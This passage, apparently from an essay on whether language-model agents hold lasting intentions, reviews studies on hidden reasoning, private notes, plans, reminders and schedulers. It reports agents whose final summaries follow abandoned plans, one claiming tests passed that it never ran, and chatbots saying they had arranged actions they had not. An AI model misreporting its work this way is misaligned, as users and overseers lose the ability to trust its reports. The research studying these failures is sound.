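Baldelli and colleagues wrote a program to play against four open models, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. After four turns they split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was X, where X was one of five words that fitted the game so far, including the revealed one. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four. They ran each combination of model and method 50 times.

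The researchers also varied what the model could see from earlier turns. In the basic version, it saw only the public conversation. Another version kept all its hidden reasoning, the text a reasoning model writes before its reply. A third had a private working memory, a short block of notes that the user never sees and that the harness puts back into the prompt at each turn. The notes had sections for goals and plans, facts, and current thoughts. In one design, a separate step updated them after every reply, and in another, the model decided when to write.

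These are the percentages of Hangman games that each model passed:

| Kept between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| All hidden reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |

The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, while the kept reasoning took about ten times as many. Four existing memory systems, which save and look up things from the conversation, scored between 0 and 14%. They had nothing useful to look up, because the word had never appeared there.

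Results were weaker when the model played a patient with a secret illness and the program asked about symptoms. Updated notes raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 96% on this task, but Qwen3 32B only from 12% to 18%. Qwen3 32B often gave the illness away, so notes help keep a secret only if the model also uses them properly.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried the ordinary chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. Each one agreed to play, said that it had a word, and answered when the user asked about the letter A. Gemini's summary of its reasoning gave the word as "GALAXY" on the first turn and "JUNGLE" on the second, when it told the user that there was no A. When the user asked whether the word was written down anywhere, all three replied that it was not.

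### What current products keep

Gemini had written "GALAXY" in its reasoning, but the word was apparently no longer there on the next turn. A turn here is everything a model does in answer to one message from the user, including all its tool calls. Reasoning models could generally keep their reasoning within a turn even then. Companies have since changed what happens to that reasoning when the user sends another message, at least for developers who build agents on their models.

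OpenAI's documentation says that models released before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 keeps it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps only the current turn's reasoning, while every Opus model since 4.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models keep all of it. OpenAI can either store the reasoning, so that the developer's program only has to point to the earlier response, or return it encrypted for the program to send back. Anthropic returns it encrypted, and the program sends it back with the next message. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini.

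If A runs on one of these models and picked 2 a.m. in its reasoning, the choice will probably still be there the next day. But that is because A did write it down, where the user can't read it. Baldelli and colleagues' version with all the hidden reasoning is the closest match to these products, and it passed most of the Hangman games.

Kept reasoning is also easier to lose than a line in a file. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that reasoning is tied to the conversation before it and to the model that produced it. If a developer moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the new model can't read the earlier reasoning and answers without it. Moving back to Fable 5.1 makes the reasoning available again. If A's harness switched models like this to save money, A could pick 2 a.m., lose the choice for an afternoon and then recover it.

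How much an agent needs its old reasoning depends on the task. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small Qwen models on tasks of eight and sixteen turns. In the chat format, letting the models reason at each turn helped a lot, and keeping their earlier reasoning helped less. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports clear gains from keeping earlier reasoning on longer work such as deep search and software engineering. On many tasks an agent can work out its earlier conclusions again from the visible transcript. Qwen3-8B seems to have done this, since it wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn without its earlier reasoning and about 3,600 with it. Bratman gives two reasons why people need intentions, and one is that intentions save them from deliberating again. But A could not work out its choice between 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. again, because nothing in the transcript favors either time.

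### Relying on a diary

An agent can act consistently without any record if the transcript would lead it to the same conclusion every time, but that falls short of an intention. The person who goes to the theater although a fresh comparison would favor the concert is guided by the earlier decision, and an agent can be guided by an earlier decision only if that decision is still stored somewhere. For language-model agents as currently designed, an intention that lasts from one turn to the next has to be in the transcript, in a file or in hidden reasoning that the product keeps. Developers normally can't read or edit the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so the best evidence about lasting intentions comes from written plans that researchers can read and change.

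People depend on written records too. Someone who arbitrarily picks Tuesday over Wednesday for a dentist's appointment and writes it in a diary may forget the choice and still turn up on the right day. Without the diary, though, most people would remember the choice for at least a few hours, even if they hadn't said it aloud. An agent has no such memory, but the harness saves its transcript automatically, while a person has to remember to write in the diary. The models that decided for themselves when to update their Hangman notes had the same problem as the person. Qwen3 32B passed 12% of its games that way, against 92% when a separate step updated the notes.

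## Written plans and task lists as guides to action

A's note about switching the reads may stay in the transcript where the model wrote it. *CP-Agent* (2025) describes an agent that works this way, with a tool for writing a to-do list but none for reading one. Other harnesses feed the list back to the model. The one built in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a plan on the first turn, stores it outside the conversation and adds the latest version to the model's input on every later turn.

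After a hundred tool calls, a five-line plan may sit in the transcript among long files, error messages and pages of earlier reasoning, all of which can also affect what the model does next. Usually nothing in the harness checks whether the next action matches the plan, so the plan's influence depends on how much weight the model gives it.

### Testing whether a plan guides

An intervention test on plan text changes the plan and leaves the task alone. An experimenter can remove the plan, alter a step, change the order of the steps or repeat the plan during the run. The results should differ depending on whether the plan guides the agent or only describes what the agent would have done anyway:

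| Change to the plan | If the plan guides the agent | If the plan only describes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The agent skips steps or takes another route | The agent works as before |
| Alter a step | The agent does the new step | The agent does the original step |
| Reorder the steps | The agent follows the new order | The agent keeps its usual order |
| Repeat it during the run | The agent returns to neglected steps | Nothing changes |

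A plan might also help without guiding any particular step, for example by keeping a weak model working longer. Experimenters can't rule this out from success rates alone, so they also have to look at what the agent did.

### Plans that developers supply

The largest test of this kind used SWE-agent, a harness for fixing reported bugs in real software projects. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 trajectories, or complete records of runs, from four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases:

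1. Navigate the code to find the source of the bug.
2. Reproduce the bug by writing a test that fails because of it.
3. Patch the code.
4. Validate the patch with tests.

The researchers compared this plan with seven other settings. One had no plan. Two left out a phase, either reproduction or validation. Two added work, either extra runs of the project's existing tests or a closing summary of the changes. One put patching before reproduction, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

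To score the runs, they labeled each action with its phase and calculated three measures between 0 and 1:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of the plan's phases that appear anywhere in the run.
- **Order compliance** depends on when each phase first appears. The researchers list these step numbers in the plan's order, find the longest rising sequence among them and divide its length by the number of phases.
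- **Phase fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan does not include.

Overall compliance is their geometric mean:

(phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent first navigated at step 5, reproduced the bug at step 1, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10, which gives [5, 1, 8, 10] in the plan's order. The longest increasing subsequence has three numbers (1, 8, 10 or 5, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. If the scores for phases and fidelity are both 1, overall compliance is (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. This score is high even though the agent wrote tests for the bug before looking for it and its patch failed. An agent that only navigated and patched would get 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity,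 or about 0.63 overall.

A high score does not show that the plan guided the agent, because the agent might have worked that way without it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, most of Devstral-small's runs still followed the standard sequence, with some other work in between, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. The plan therefore largely matched Devstral-small's existing habits, but it led the DeepSeek models to take steps they otherwise tended to skip. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, with a small drop for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and a large one for DeepSeek-R1.

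When their plan omitted the phase of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced it less consistently than when they had no plan, and they fixed notably fewer bugs. This is good evidence that the plan was guiding them, since both models already had the habit of reproducing bugs and the incomplete plan partly suppressed it. DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse, but its results are harder to interpret because in 349 cases it wrote its tool calls in a format that the harness couldn't carry out.

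Changing the order of the plan's steps had less effect. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before patching them, despite the new instructions. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigating to patching, as it had with no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps worked better. It raised success across the models and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the transcript grows.

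Some of the best evidence for guidance comes from bugs that a model could fix only without the plan. After repeating their runs to remove chance results, Liu and colleagues had 31 such cases across the four models. The standard plan had led the model to write a test that reproduced the bug, the model had got the test wrong, and it then went through cycle after cycle of patching and failing. A plan that only described the agent's behavior could not have cost it these fixes. (The researchers suspect that some of the successes without a plan came from bugs the model had seen in training.)

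Developers wrote all of these plans, though, and gave them to the models as instructions. The results show that models partly follow plans they are given, but an intention would have to be a plan that the agent itself had settled on.

### Plans that agents write themselves

Agents often depart from their own plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. In 2,646 of them, the researchers could recover both a plan that the agent had stated and a log of its actions. They sorted planned steps and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how far the two diverged:

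divergence = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence ÷ number of planned steps)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads the file, runs the tests and then edits. The two records share a series of two steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. In the real sessions, the median divergence was also 0.33 and the mean was 0.357. On average, agents skipped 27.7% of the steps they had stated.

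These figures could be off in either direction. Because the method compares only types of action, an agent that planned to run the tests gets credit for running any command at about the right point. But the researchers used a language model to extract the plans, and 33 of the 171 extracted steps they checked by hand were not in the agent's text.

Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this to Lucy Suchman's argument from the 1980s that plans are resources people draw on as they act, rather than controllers of what they do. Bratman's theory also allows for departures, since planners fill in and revise partial plans as they learn more. But a log of actions can't show whether the agent dropped a step for a reason or simply stopped acting on it, which is the distinction that matters here.

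The agents' final reports don't help much either, since they mentioned about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also calculated how well the sequence of actions in each report matched the plan and subtracted how well it matched the log. The median difference was zero, but the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to match the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55).

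Part of this rise follows from how the measure is defined. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the difference can't be positive. That does not explain why, in the sessions with the most divergence, reports typically matched the abandoned plan better than they matched the log. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. If agent A skipped its check of the order counts but reported doing it, B might rely on a check that never happened, and so might A after compaction.

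Controlled experiments also show agents leaving their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then act in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in the transcript. The three sets of tasks covered simulated housework, websites and software bugs. A plan counted as kept if the agent carried out every step in order, even with other actions in between. Agents kept their plans in about 22% to 45% of runs in eight of the nine pairings of model and task set, and in 12% in the ninth. They kept longer plans less often. In the simulated housework, Gemma-4-26B kept half of its plans of four or five steps and 5% of those with six or seven.

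These scores depend on judgments about which action matches which step. On 100 runs, the matching program agreed with two human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other, but agreement was low (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Writing a plan also made little difference to success. Across four sets of tasks and three models, the success rates of agents that wrote a plan first were within five percentage points of those of agents that wrote none. Results improved when Oota and colleagues replaced the ordinary loop with programs that enforced the plan. The best of these programs raised DeepSeek-V4's success on housework from 48% to 92%, but it had extra chances because it tried several plans and picked the most promising result. A program that made one plan and followed it without changes reached 56%.

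Even a real gain from enforcement would not show that the model was committed to its plan, because the program determines what happens next and the model only carries out the current step. If the agent includes its program, the agent as a whole does keep to its plan, but only as a washing machine keeps to its cycle. Unlike a program that never replans, Bratman's planner can also reconsider when something important changes.

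### Removing the task list

Fan and colleagues tested a task list by taking it away. They ran four models on 500 software bugs, with and without the list that their harness fed back every turn:

| Model | Bugs fixed with list | Bugs fixed without | Cost per task with list | Cost per task without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | $0.34 | $0.25 |
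| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | $2.33 | $3.31 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | $3.14 | $4.65 |

The weakest model needed the list mainly to keep going. Without it, 69% of its runs ended before the agent had edited any code, compared with 28% when it had the list. For the two strongest models, the list mostly cut out repeated checking after the fix, which reduced the cost by about 30%. In both cases the list changed when the agent stopped. Fan and colleagues removed the list, its instructions and its tool together, and never changed what was on the list, so their results don't show whether particular items guided particular actions.

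Smaller tests also give mixed results. CP-Agent's developers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its to-do tool on 40 constraint problems, where a solution must satisfy a set of rules. The tool helped on three hard problems that the agent had previously failed, but maintaining the list seemed to distract it on some others. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), an agent using GPT 5.5 played 25 games, and the researchers cleared its workspace, including its notes, after every call. This lowered its score by about four points when it relied on its notes and by almost nothing when it also had a searchable log, so notes matter more when they are the agent's only record.

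A plan can also affect an agent through text that the agent writes later. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan for a simulated household task and let it continue. They then replayed the history without the exchange that contained the plan and compared the model's activations just before each action. The difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means that the activations point in the same direction. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over the run.

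The agent's later thoughts and actions often restated parts of the plan, and these restatements stayed in both versions, so the sharp drop in Llama doesn't mean that the plan had stopped mattering. Similarly, a person following a recipe may stop looking at it once the ingredients are on the counter, and hiding it then would change little.

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when the harness cuts old text. Llama succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, in 22.0% with only the instructions and the last four messages, and in 20.7% with those and the plan. The plan was of little use without the rest of the history, which included where the agent had been and what it had found. The researchers did not keep the results for individual tasks, so small differences between these figures mean little.

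### Does written reasoning cause the action?

If these plans affect what the model does, most do so through reasoning that the model writes just before it acts. But that reasoning could merely describe a decision the model had already made. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that inserts a hint into the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If the reasoning only describes an earlier decision, the hint should make no difference.

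*Computation, Not Memory* goes further by swapping whole passages of reasoning. Its agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file had started out locked, and let the model reason about each. With the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. When they replaced that with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though its transcript showed that the file was locked. It moved the file in 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked, so the reasoning almost entirely determined whether the model moved the file here.

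The content of the reasoning mattered, since a row of dots of the same length gave none of the benefit. But when the researchers changed only the sentences about whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair. The action seems to depend more on the reasoning's conclusion about what to do than on any single fact in it. Qwen3.5-9B responded to the swap in the same way in these pairs, but swaps had little effect on it when the file's lock had changed during the run.

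Older notes had a weaker and sometimes harmful influence. In another test, the agent's notes correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and then an event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 of 75 without them. When it reasoned first, it still moved the file in 21 of 75 cases with its notes. An intention should persist when a minor detail changes, but the lock should have stopped the agent.

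A model can also settle on an action well before its reasoning states one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid, interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose a direction. Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave the direction it would eventually choose a probability of 35%, compared with 25% for a random choice among four directions. By the last quarter, this had risen to 92%. In the typical decision, the preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a clear choice, it usually did so hundreds of tokens later.

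The early part of the reasoning still seems to produce the choice rather than just describe it, though much of the rest comes after the choice. The model's preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, and when Okcu and colleagues transplanted part of the reasoning from another decision, the model's choice followed the transplanted part. Some decisions may form even earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for a reasoning model's decision to use a tool in its activations before it has written any reasoning, and suppresses or injects that signal to see how the reasoning changes.

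If editing a text doesn't change what a model does, that is only weak evidence that the text has no effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one case in which inserting a sentence left a model's plan unchanged, and another in which a sentence resampled from the model changed the plan. Inserted text may have no effect because it doesn't fit the model's own reasoning. An experimenter who edits A's task list should therefore write the new line the way A would have written it.

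These experiments show that reasoning written just before an action can direct it. A future-directed intention has to direct action after a long interval, and the stale notes suggest that old text does this less reliably than new reasoning.

### Planning ahead or working out each step

Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may do this by following plans, but they could also work out each step afresh from the goal and the current state of the work. A half-finished program contains a lot of information about what to do next, such as missing functions and failing tests, so someone who had never seen the plan could often continue the job.

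Some older models did badly when they chose one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models puzzles such as stacking blocks and assigning hospital beds, and checked every action against exact rules. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 78% of the solvable puzzles when it reasoned and then wrote a complete plan, 58% when it wrote the plan without reasoning first, and at most 40% when it chose one action at a time.

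The researchers proved that acting step by step need not be harder than planning everything in advance in their setup, because an agent could always write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and the researchers suspect that they committed to each action before they had a complete plan. However, the test was harsher than most real work, where an agent sees an error and tries again, because a single impossible action ended the run. None of the four models had the training for long reasoning that current agents have.

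The stronger models that Fan and colleagues tested did about as well without a task list as with one, which fits the idea that capable agents can work out the next step as they go. But these models could still plan in their ordinary reasoning, which remained in the transcript, so removing the list did not remove all their plans.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a choice that the goal and the work so far leave open. Suppose A still has to move two services, billing and search, and the order makes no difference. A's list puts billing first. The experimenter could swap the two lines before A starts on either. An agent that works out each step from the goal would have no reason to follow the new order, while one that relies on its list would.

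Even then, A might only be continuing whatever order it finds in its transcript. The experimenter could check by replacing A's list with a text that gives the same order but has no authority over A, such as an old log of another team's move. If A follows the log as readily as its own list, the list has no special standing as A's plan. None of these studies makes that comparison with a list the agent wrote itself.

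## Acting later on a cue

B will need hours to finish its tests, and A has other work to do in the meantime. When the tests pass, A should switch the reads without anyone telling it to. Psychologists call this skill prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intended action at a later time or cue while doing something else. It is the most literal test of a future-directed intention, because such an intention is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it when the time comes.

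Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, borrow a division of this skill into four stages from psychology. In an agent loop, each stage happens in a different place:

1. **Forming the intention.** The model writes the decision down, either in plan text or in reasoning that the harness keeps.
2. **Keeping it.** The harness stores that text. The model itself does nothing between calls.
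3. **Noticing the cue.** The model can react only to what its transcript contains when the harness calls it. If B's message goes straight into the transcript, A only has to connect it with the line in its list. If B saves its results in a file, A has to think of looking there. If A has ended its turn, some event has to start its loop again.
4. **Carrying it out.** The model writes a tool call and the harness runs it. The agent also needs a record that it has made the switch, or it may try to do it twice.

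### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to test prospective memory in people. The benchmark covers seven days in 80 steps. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue. It also gets a menu of other actions that mixes real tasks with lures, and should select only the tasks that are due. Some tasks are due at a set time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Others depend on an event, such as a slot opening in an appointment portal. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other channels unless it asks. During the week, eleven updates cancel, change or reschedule tasks.

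The score, F1, falls both when the agent misses a task and when it does something that isn't due:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

An agent that does 8 of 10 due tasks, along with 4 actions that aren't due, scores 16/22, or 73%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models under eight configurations. The last two configurations in the table apply different voting rules to existing output from the three specialist agents.

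| Configuration | Average F1 | F1 of GPT-5.4 | Wrong actions, all models | Checks of hidden channels, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 72.5% | 199 | 106 |
| With a to-do list | 62.8% | 73.5% | 134 | 118 |
| With periodic reminders to check channels, if the agent turns them on | 65.1% | 79.1% | 178 | 130 |
| With automatic reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 63.8% | 422 | 172 |
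| With automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 74.1% | 489 | 203 |
| Three specialist agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 56.5% | 273 | 1,661 |
| The same specialists, majority vote | 37.2% | 38.9% | 655 | 1,661 |
| The same specialists, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 49.2% | 279 | 1,661 |

The 65.1% that Liu and Gabriel attribute to a GPT-5.4 agent in their abstract is the average score of all eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with optional reminders, the highest score of any model in any configuration. Each model went through the same week once per configuration, so small differences mean little.

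The agents had the most trouble noticing the cue. With optional reminders, they completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock and 10.0% of those that required checking another hidden channel. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the library's notices. Checking more often wasn't enough, since the three specialists checked far more often than a single agent and scored worse.

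The agents also had trouble with tasks from earlier days and with changes of plan, and no configuration got more than half of either kind right. In one run, GPT-5.4 had two tasks to do at the same step, and it did the one in plain view but not the one it had heard about on an earlier day. In another, Qwen3-32B checked the clock at 11:00 and gave the usual medication but missed a task that an update had moved to that time.

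A to-do list of up to five items raised the scores of six of the eight models and lowered those of GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large. PM-Bench is easier than A's situation in one respect. A has no menu, but the agent in PM-Bench has one that shows the open tasks at every step, which gives it a hint about what it may have to do, though not about when.

### Remembering a fact and acting on it

The third stage also seems to be the weak point in *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its running example, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi and, much later, says "I've arrived," at which point the model should remind the user about the cello. In matched tests, the researchers asked directly where the cello was. Leading models answered about 98% of these questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but their unprompted reminders became clearly less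 reliable as the conversations grew.

GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 73% of cases, but in only 37% when the message with the cue also contained another request. A would face the same difficulty if the news about B's tests arrived together with a question from the user. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave the reminder in 95% of cases over both kinds, but when the user had already dealt with the problem and no reminder was needed, it handled only 44% of cases correctly. Giving the cello reminder also isn't quite the model's own intention, because the model never undertook to do it.

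Bei and colleagues built a memory system that distinguishes three states of an intention. An intention is pending while the system still holds it, ready when the current evidence shows that it is time to act, and issued when the agent has sent out the action. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once the manager approves them. A discussion of revisions may remind the agent of the request, but the intention is still only pending. The approval notice makes it ready, and the agent issues it by sending the slides. The system then drops a one-time intention so that the agent doesn't send the slides again. If the agent doesn't issue a ready intention, for example because it has reached its limit on actions for that step, the intention stays pending.

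Bei and colleagues tested this on PM-Bench with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. F1 averaged 47.9% with no memory system, 69.5% with the best competing system and 73.2% with their own. Part of their system's lead came from feedback on finished days, which the competing systems didn't get. In repeated runs on three models, the lead was 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 without it.

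Making the system discard its pending intentions at each new event lowered F1 by only about two points on the two models tested. This may be because PM-Bench's menu partly retains the intentions for the system. On Claude Haiku 4.5, showing the system the latest events instead of the evidence linked to each intention lowered F1 by 8.5 points. Looking back at the user's original request seems to help the system judge whether it is time to act.

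### How much a program can take over

In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) had a program do more of the work. Their system keeps a list of intentions, each recorded as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). The program maintains the list and checks clock times, while the model fills in the records and judges whether an event counts as the trigger. On PM-Bench, this raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9% and that of Gemma-E2B, a very small model, from 4.2% to 66.2%. With memory systems that look up past notes, Gemma-E2B scored below 7%.

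A program is less helpful when it overrules the model about whether a cue has arrived. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) ran PM-Bench on two Qwen models and varied how the models received the record of tasks. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when it was shown the record and 70% to 72% when a program showed it what was due or blocked other actions. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with only its transcript and 55% when the program blocked actions it classified as not due. In a typical run, the program blocked about 22 actions, 17 of which were due.

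The program did much better in a second test, which depended on whether a step had already happened. A user went through a project with the agent, which had to do each step exactly once, even if the user mentioned a finished step again. Without reasoning at each turn, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects with only the transcript, 55% with an accurate checklist, and 98% when the program refused repeated, canceled and premature steps.

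The same test bears on whether an agent's own list affects it differently from one it is given. Qwen3-235B completed 70% of projects when it kept its own list, which nobody checked for errors, and 55% with the accurate checklist. The researchers suggest that writing the state of a task binds a model more strongly than reading it. But writing also makes the model work out the status of each step for itself, which could help even if the model has no commitment to the list. On PM-Bench, by contrast, the supplied record worked better than the agent's own.

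The models in these PM-Bench tests are all weaker than the best current ones, which may score much higher.

### Promises without the means

An agent can also fail at the first stage by announcing a later action and doing nothing to make it possible. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" normally won't run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or harness can carry it out.

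The researchers gave models 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning, in five setups. One setup had no tools, another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass a request to human staff. With no tools, their checker marked a response as a failure if it promised a later action or claimed to have already arranged one. With a scheduler, it also counted promises that required the scheduler when the model hadn't called it, except in replies that mainly asked the user for a detail such as the time.

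| Model | Failed responses, no tools | Promises without the needed call, scheduler available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 10% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% | 9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 1% |

Across the four small models, 45.9% of responses failed when the models had no tools. In 37.2% of all responses the model made an empty promise, and in 8.7% it said it had already done something it hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol usually told the user it couldn't do what they asked.

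The test used only single-turn requests and mock tools that returned fixed results. The checker looked only for a call to the right kind of tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. Tang and colleagues calculate that even if every false alarm by the checker counted as a success, the four small models would still fail at least 31.5% of the time without tools. About half of the requests came from templates, and models failed more often on these than on the ones taken from existing collections of voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages.

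"I'll remind you at 9 a.m." sounds like an expression of intention. A person can settle the matter by saying it, because the person will still be around at 9 a.m. and may well remember. When a chatbot says it, the sentence stays in the transcript, but the model won't receive that transcript at 9 a.m. unless the user happens to write then. If a scheduler is available, the model could settle the matter by calling the scheduler. Leaving out the call is a failure of means-end coherence. It is a more urgent failure than that of a traveler who has until Sunday to arrange a ride to the airport, because the chatbot's chance to make the call ends with its turn.

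But an impossible promise doesn't prove there was no intention. A person can intend to phone a friend tonight without knowing that the phone is broken, and some of these models may have been similarly mistaken about their situation. When Tang and colleagues added a few plain facts to the prompt, including that the model runs only when the user writes, the failure rate without tools fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. The same facts made no difference to the failure rate when the models already had a scheduler and a description of it.

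### Timers and alarms

Suppose B's tests have passed and A decides to wait for a quiet hour to switch reads. It calls a scheduler and ends its turn. At 2 a.m. the harness adds "switch reads now" to the transcript and calls the model, which makes the switch. One could object that A remembered nothing, because the program stored the plan and tracked the time, and A only followed an instruction.

People rely on devices in much the same way. Someone who sets an alarm for a pill at nine, and doesn't think of it again until the alarm rings, still takes the pill because they intended to. They didn't have to notice that it was nine, but they decided to set the alarm and know what it is for. If using an alarm doesn't mean the person lacks the intention, using a scheduler doesn't automatically mean that A lacks it.

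The comparison is weaker for the hours in between. Most people who set an alarm still know about the pill, and wouldn't agree to be somewhere without it at nine. If compaction has removed A's request from the transcript and only the scheduler has a copy, nothing in the transcript will stop A from deleting the new database at midnight. (Whether the scheduler's copy could itself be part of A's intention depends on whether the whole harness is the agent.)

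People also usually recognize their own alarms, and would wonder about one they hadn't set. An experimenter could test whether A would do the same by having the timer deliver an instruction that A never scheduled. If A carries it out as readily as one it had scheduled, without appearing to check it against its plans, then A's earlier decision has little effect beyond setting the timer.

A timer could also run the switch command directly, without calling the model. A could then not stop the switch at 2 a.m., even if the new database had lost data at 1 a.m. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, describes a chat system that avoids this. A program controls the clock and keeps a queue of future actions, and a language model judges what to do with them. A "Send" action stores the text of a message, usually for a short delay, while a "Reconsider" action stores only a time for deciding whether to say anything.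 Before any message is sent, the model must accept the action, change it, postpone it or cancel it in light of what has happened since it was queued. For example, if the system plans to wish a user luck with an interview and the user then says the interview is off, the model can cancel the message. Yang built a prototype and illustrates it with a dialogue of this kind, but reports no measurements.

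Yang cites Bratman's work on plans as partial commitments, and a queue of unsent messages is a partial plan of a sort. But a Reconsider action is closer to an intention to decide than to an intention to act. A Send action is closer to an intention to act, but the model has to approve each one when it falls due, whether or not anything has changed. Someone who treated a plan to go to the theater this way would decide again at the door every time. The approval could be lighter if the model only checked for a relevant change and otherwise kept to the plan. Yang's design allows either kind of approval, so only tests of a particular model could show whether its earlier decision still affects whether it sends the message.

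## Stability: when agents keep or drop a goal

Under Bratman's norm of stability, an agent shouldn't drop an intention on a whim or keep it against good reason. An agent that reconsiders every plan when it falls due gains little from having decided earlier. An agent that never reconsiders would switch reads to the new database at 2 a.m. even if that database had lost data an hour before.

### Persistent goals

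In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two AI researchers who were building on Bratman, gave a formal definition of this kind of commitment in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment". On their definition, an agent has a persistent goal if:

1. It believes that the goal has not been achieved yet.
2. It has chosen a future in which the goal is achieved.
3. It will not give this up until it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be.

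Cohen and Levesque described an agent that meets only these conditions as fanatical. Suppose the user tells A that the shop is closing and nobody needs the new database. A fanatical agent would carry on, because the move is unfinished and still possible. They therefore allowed a weaker kind of persistent goal, which the agent can also drop when it stops believing its reason for adopting it. A's reason might be that the user wants the service moved. They define an intention as a persistent goal of having done something, where the agent knows what it is doing as it does it.

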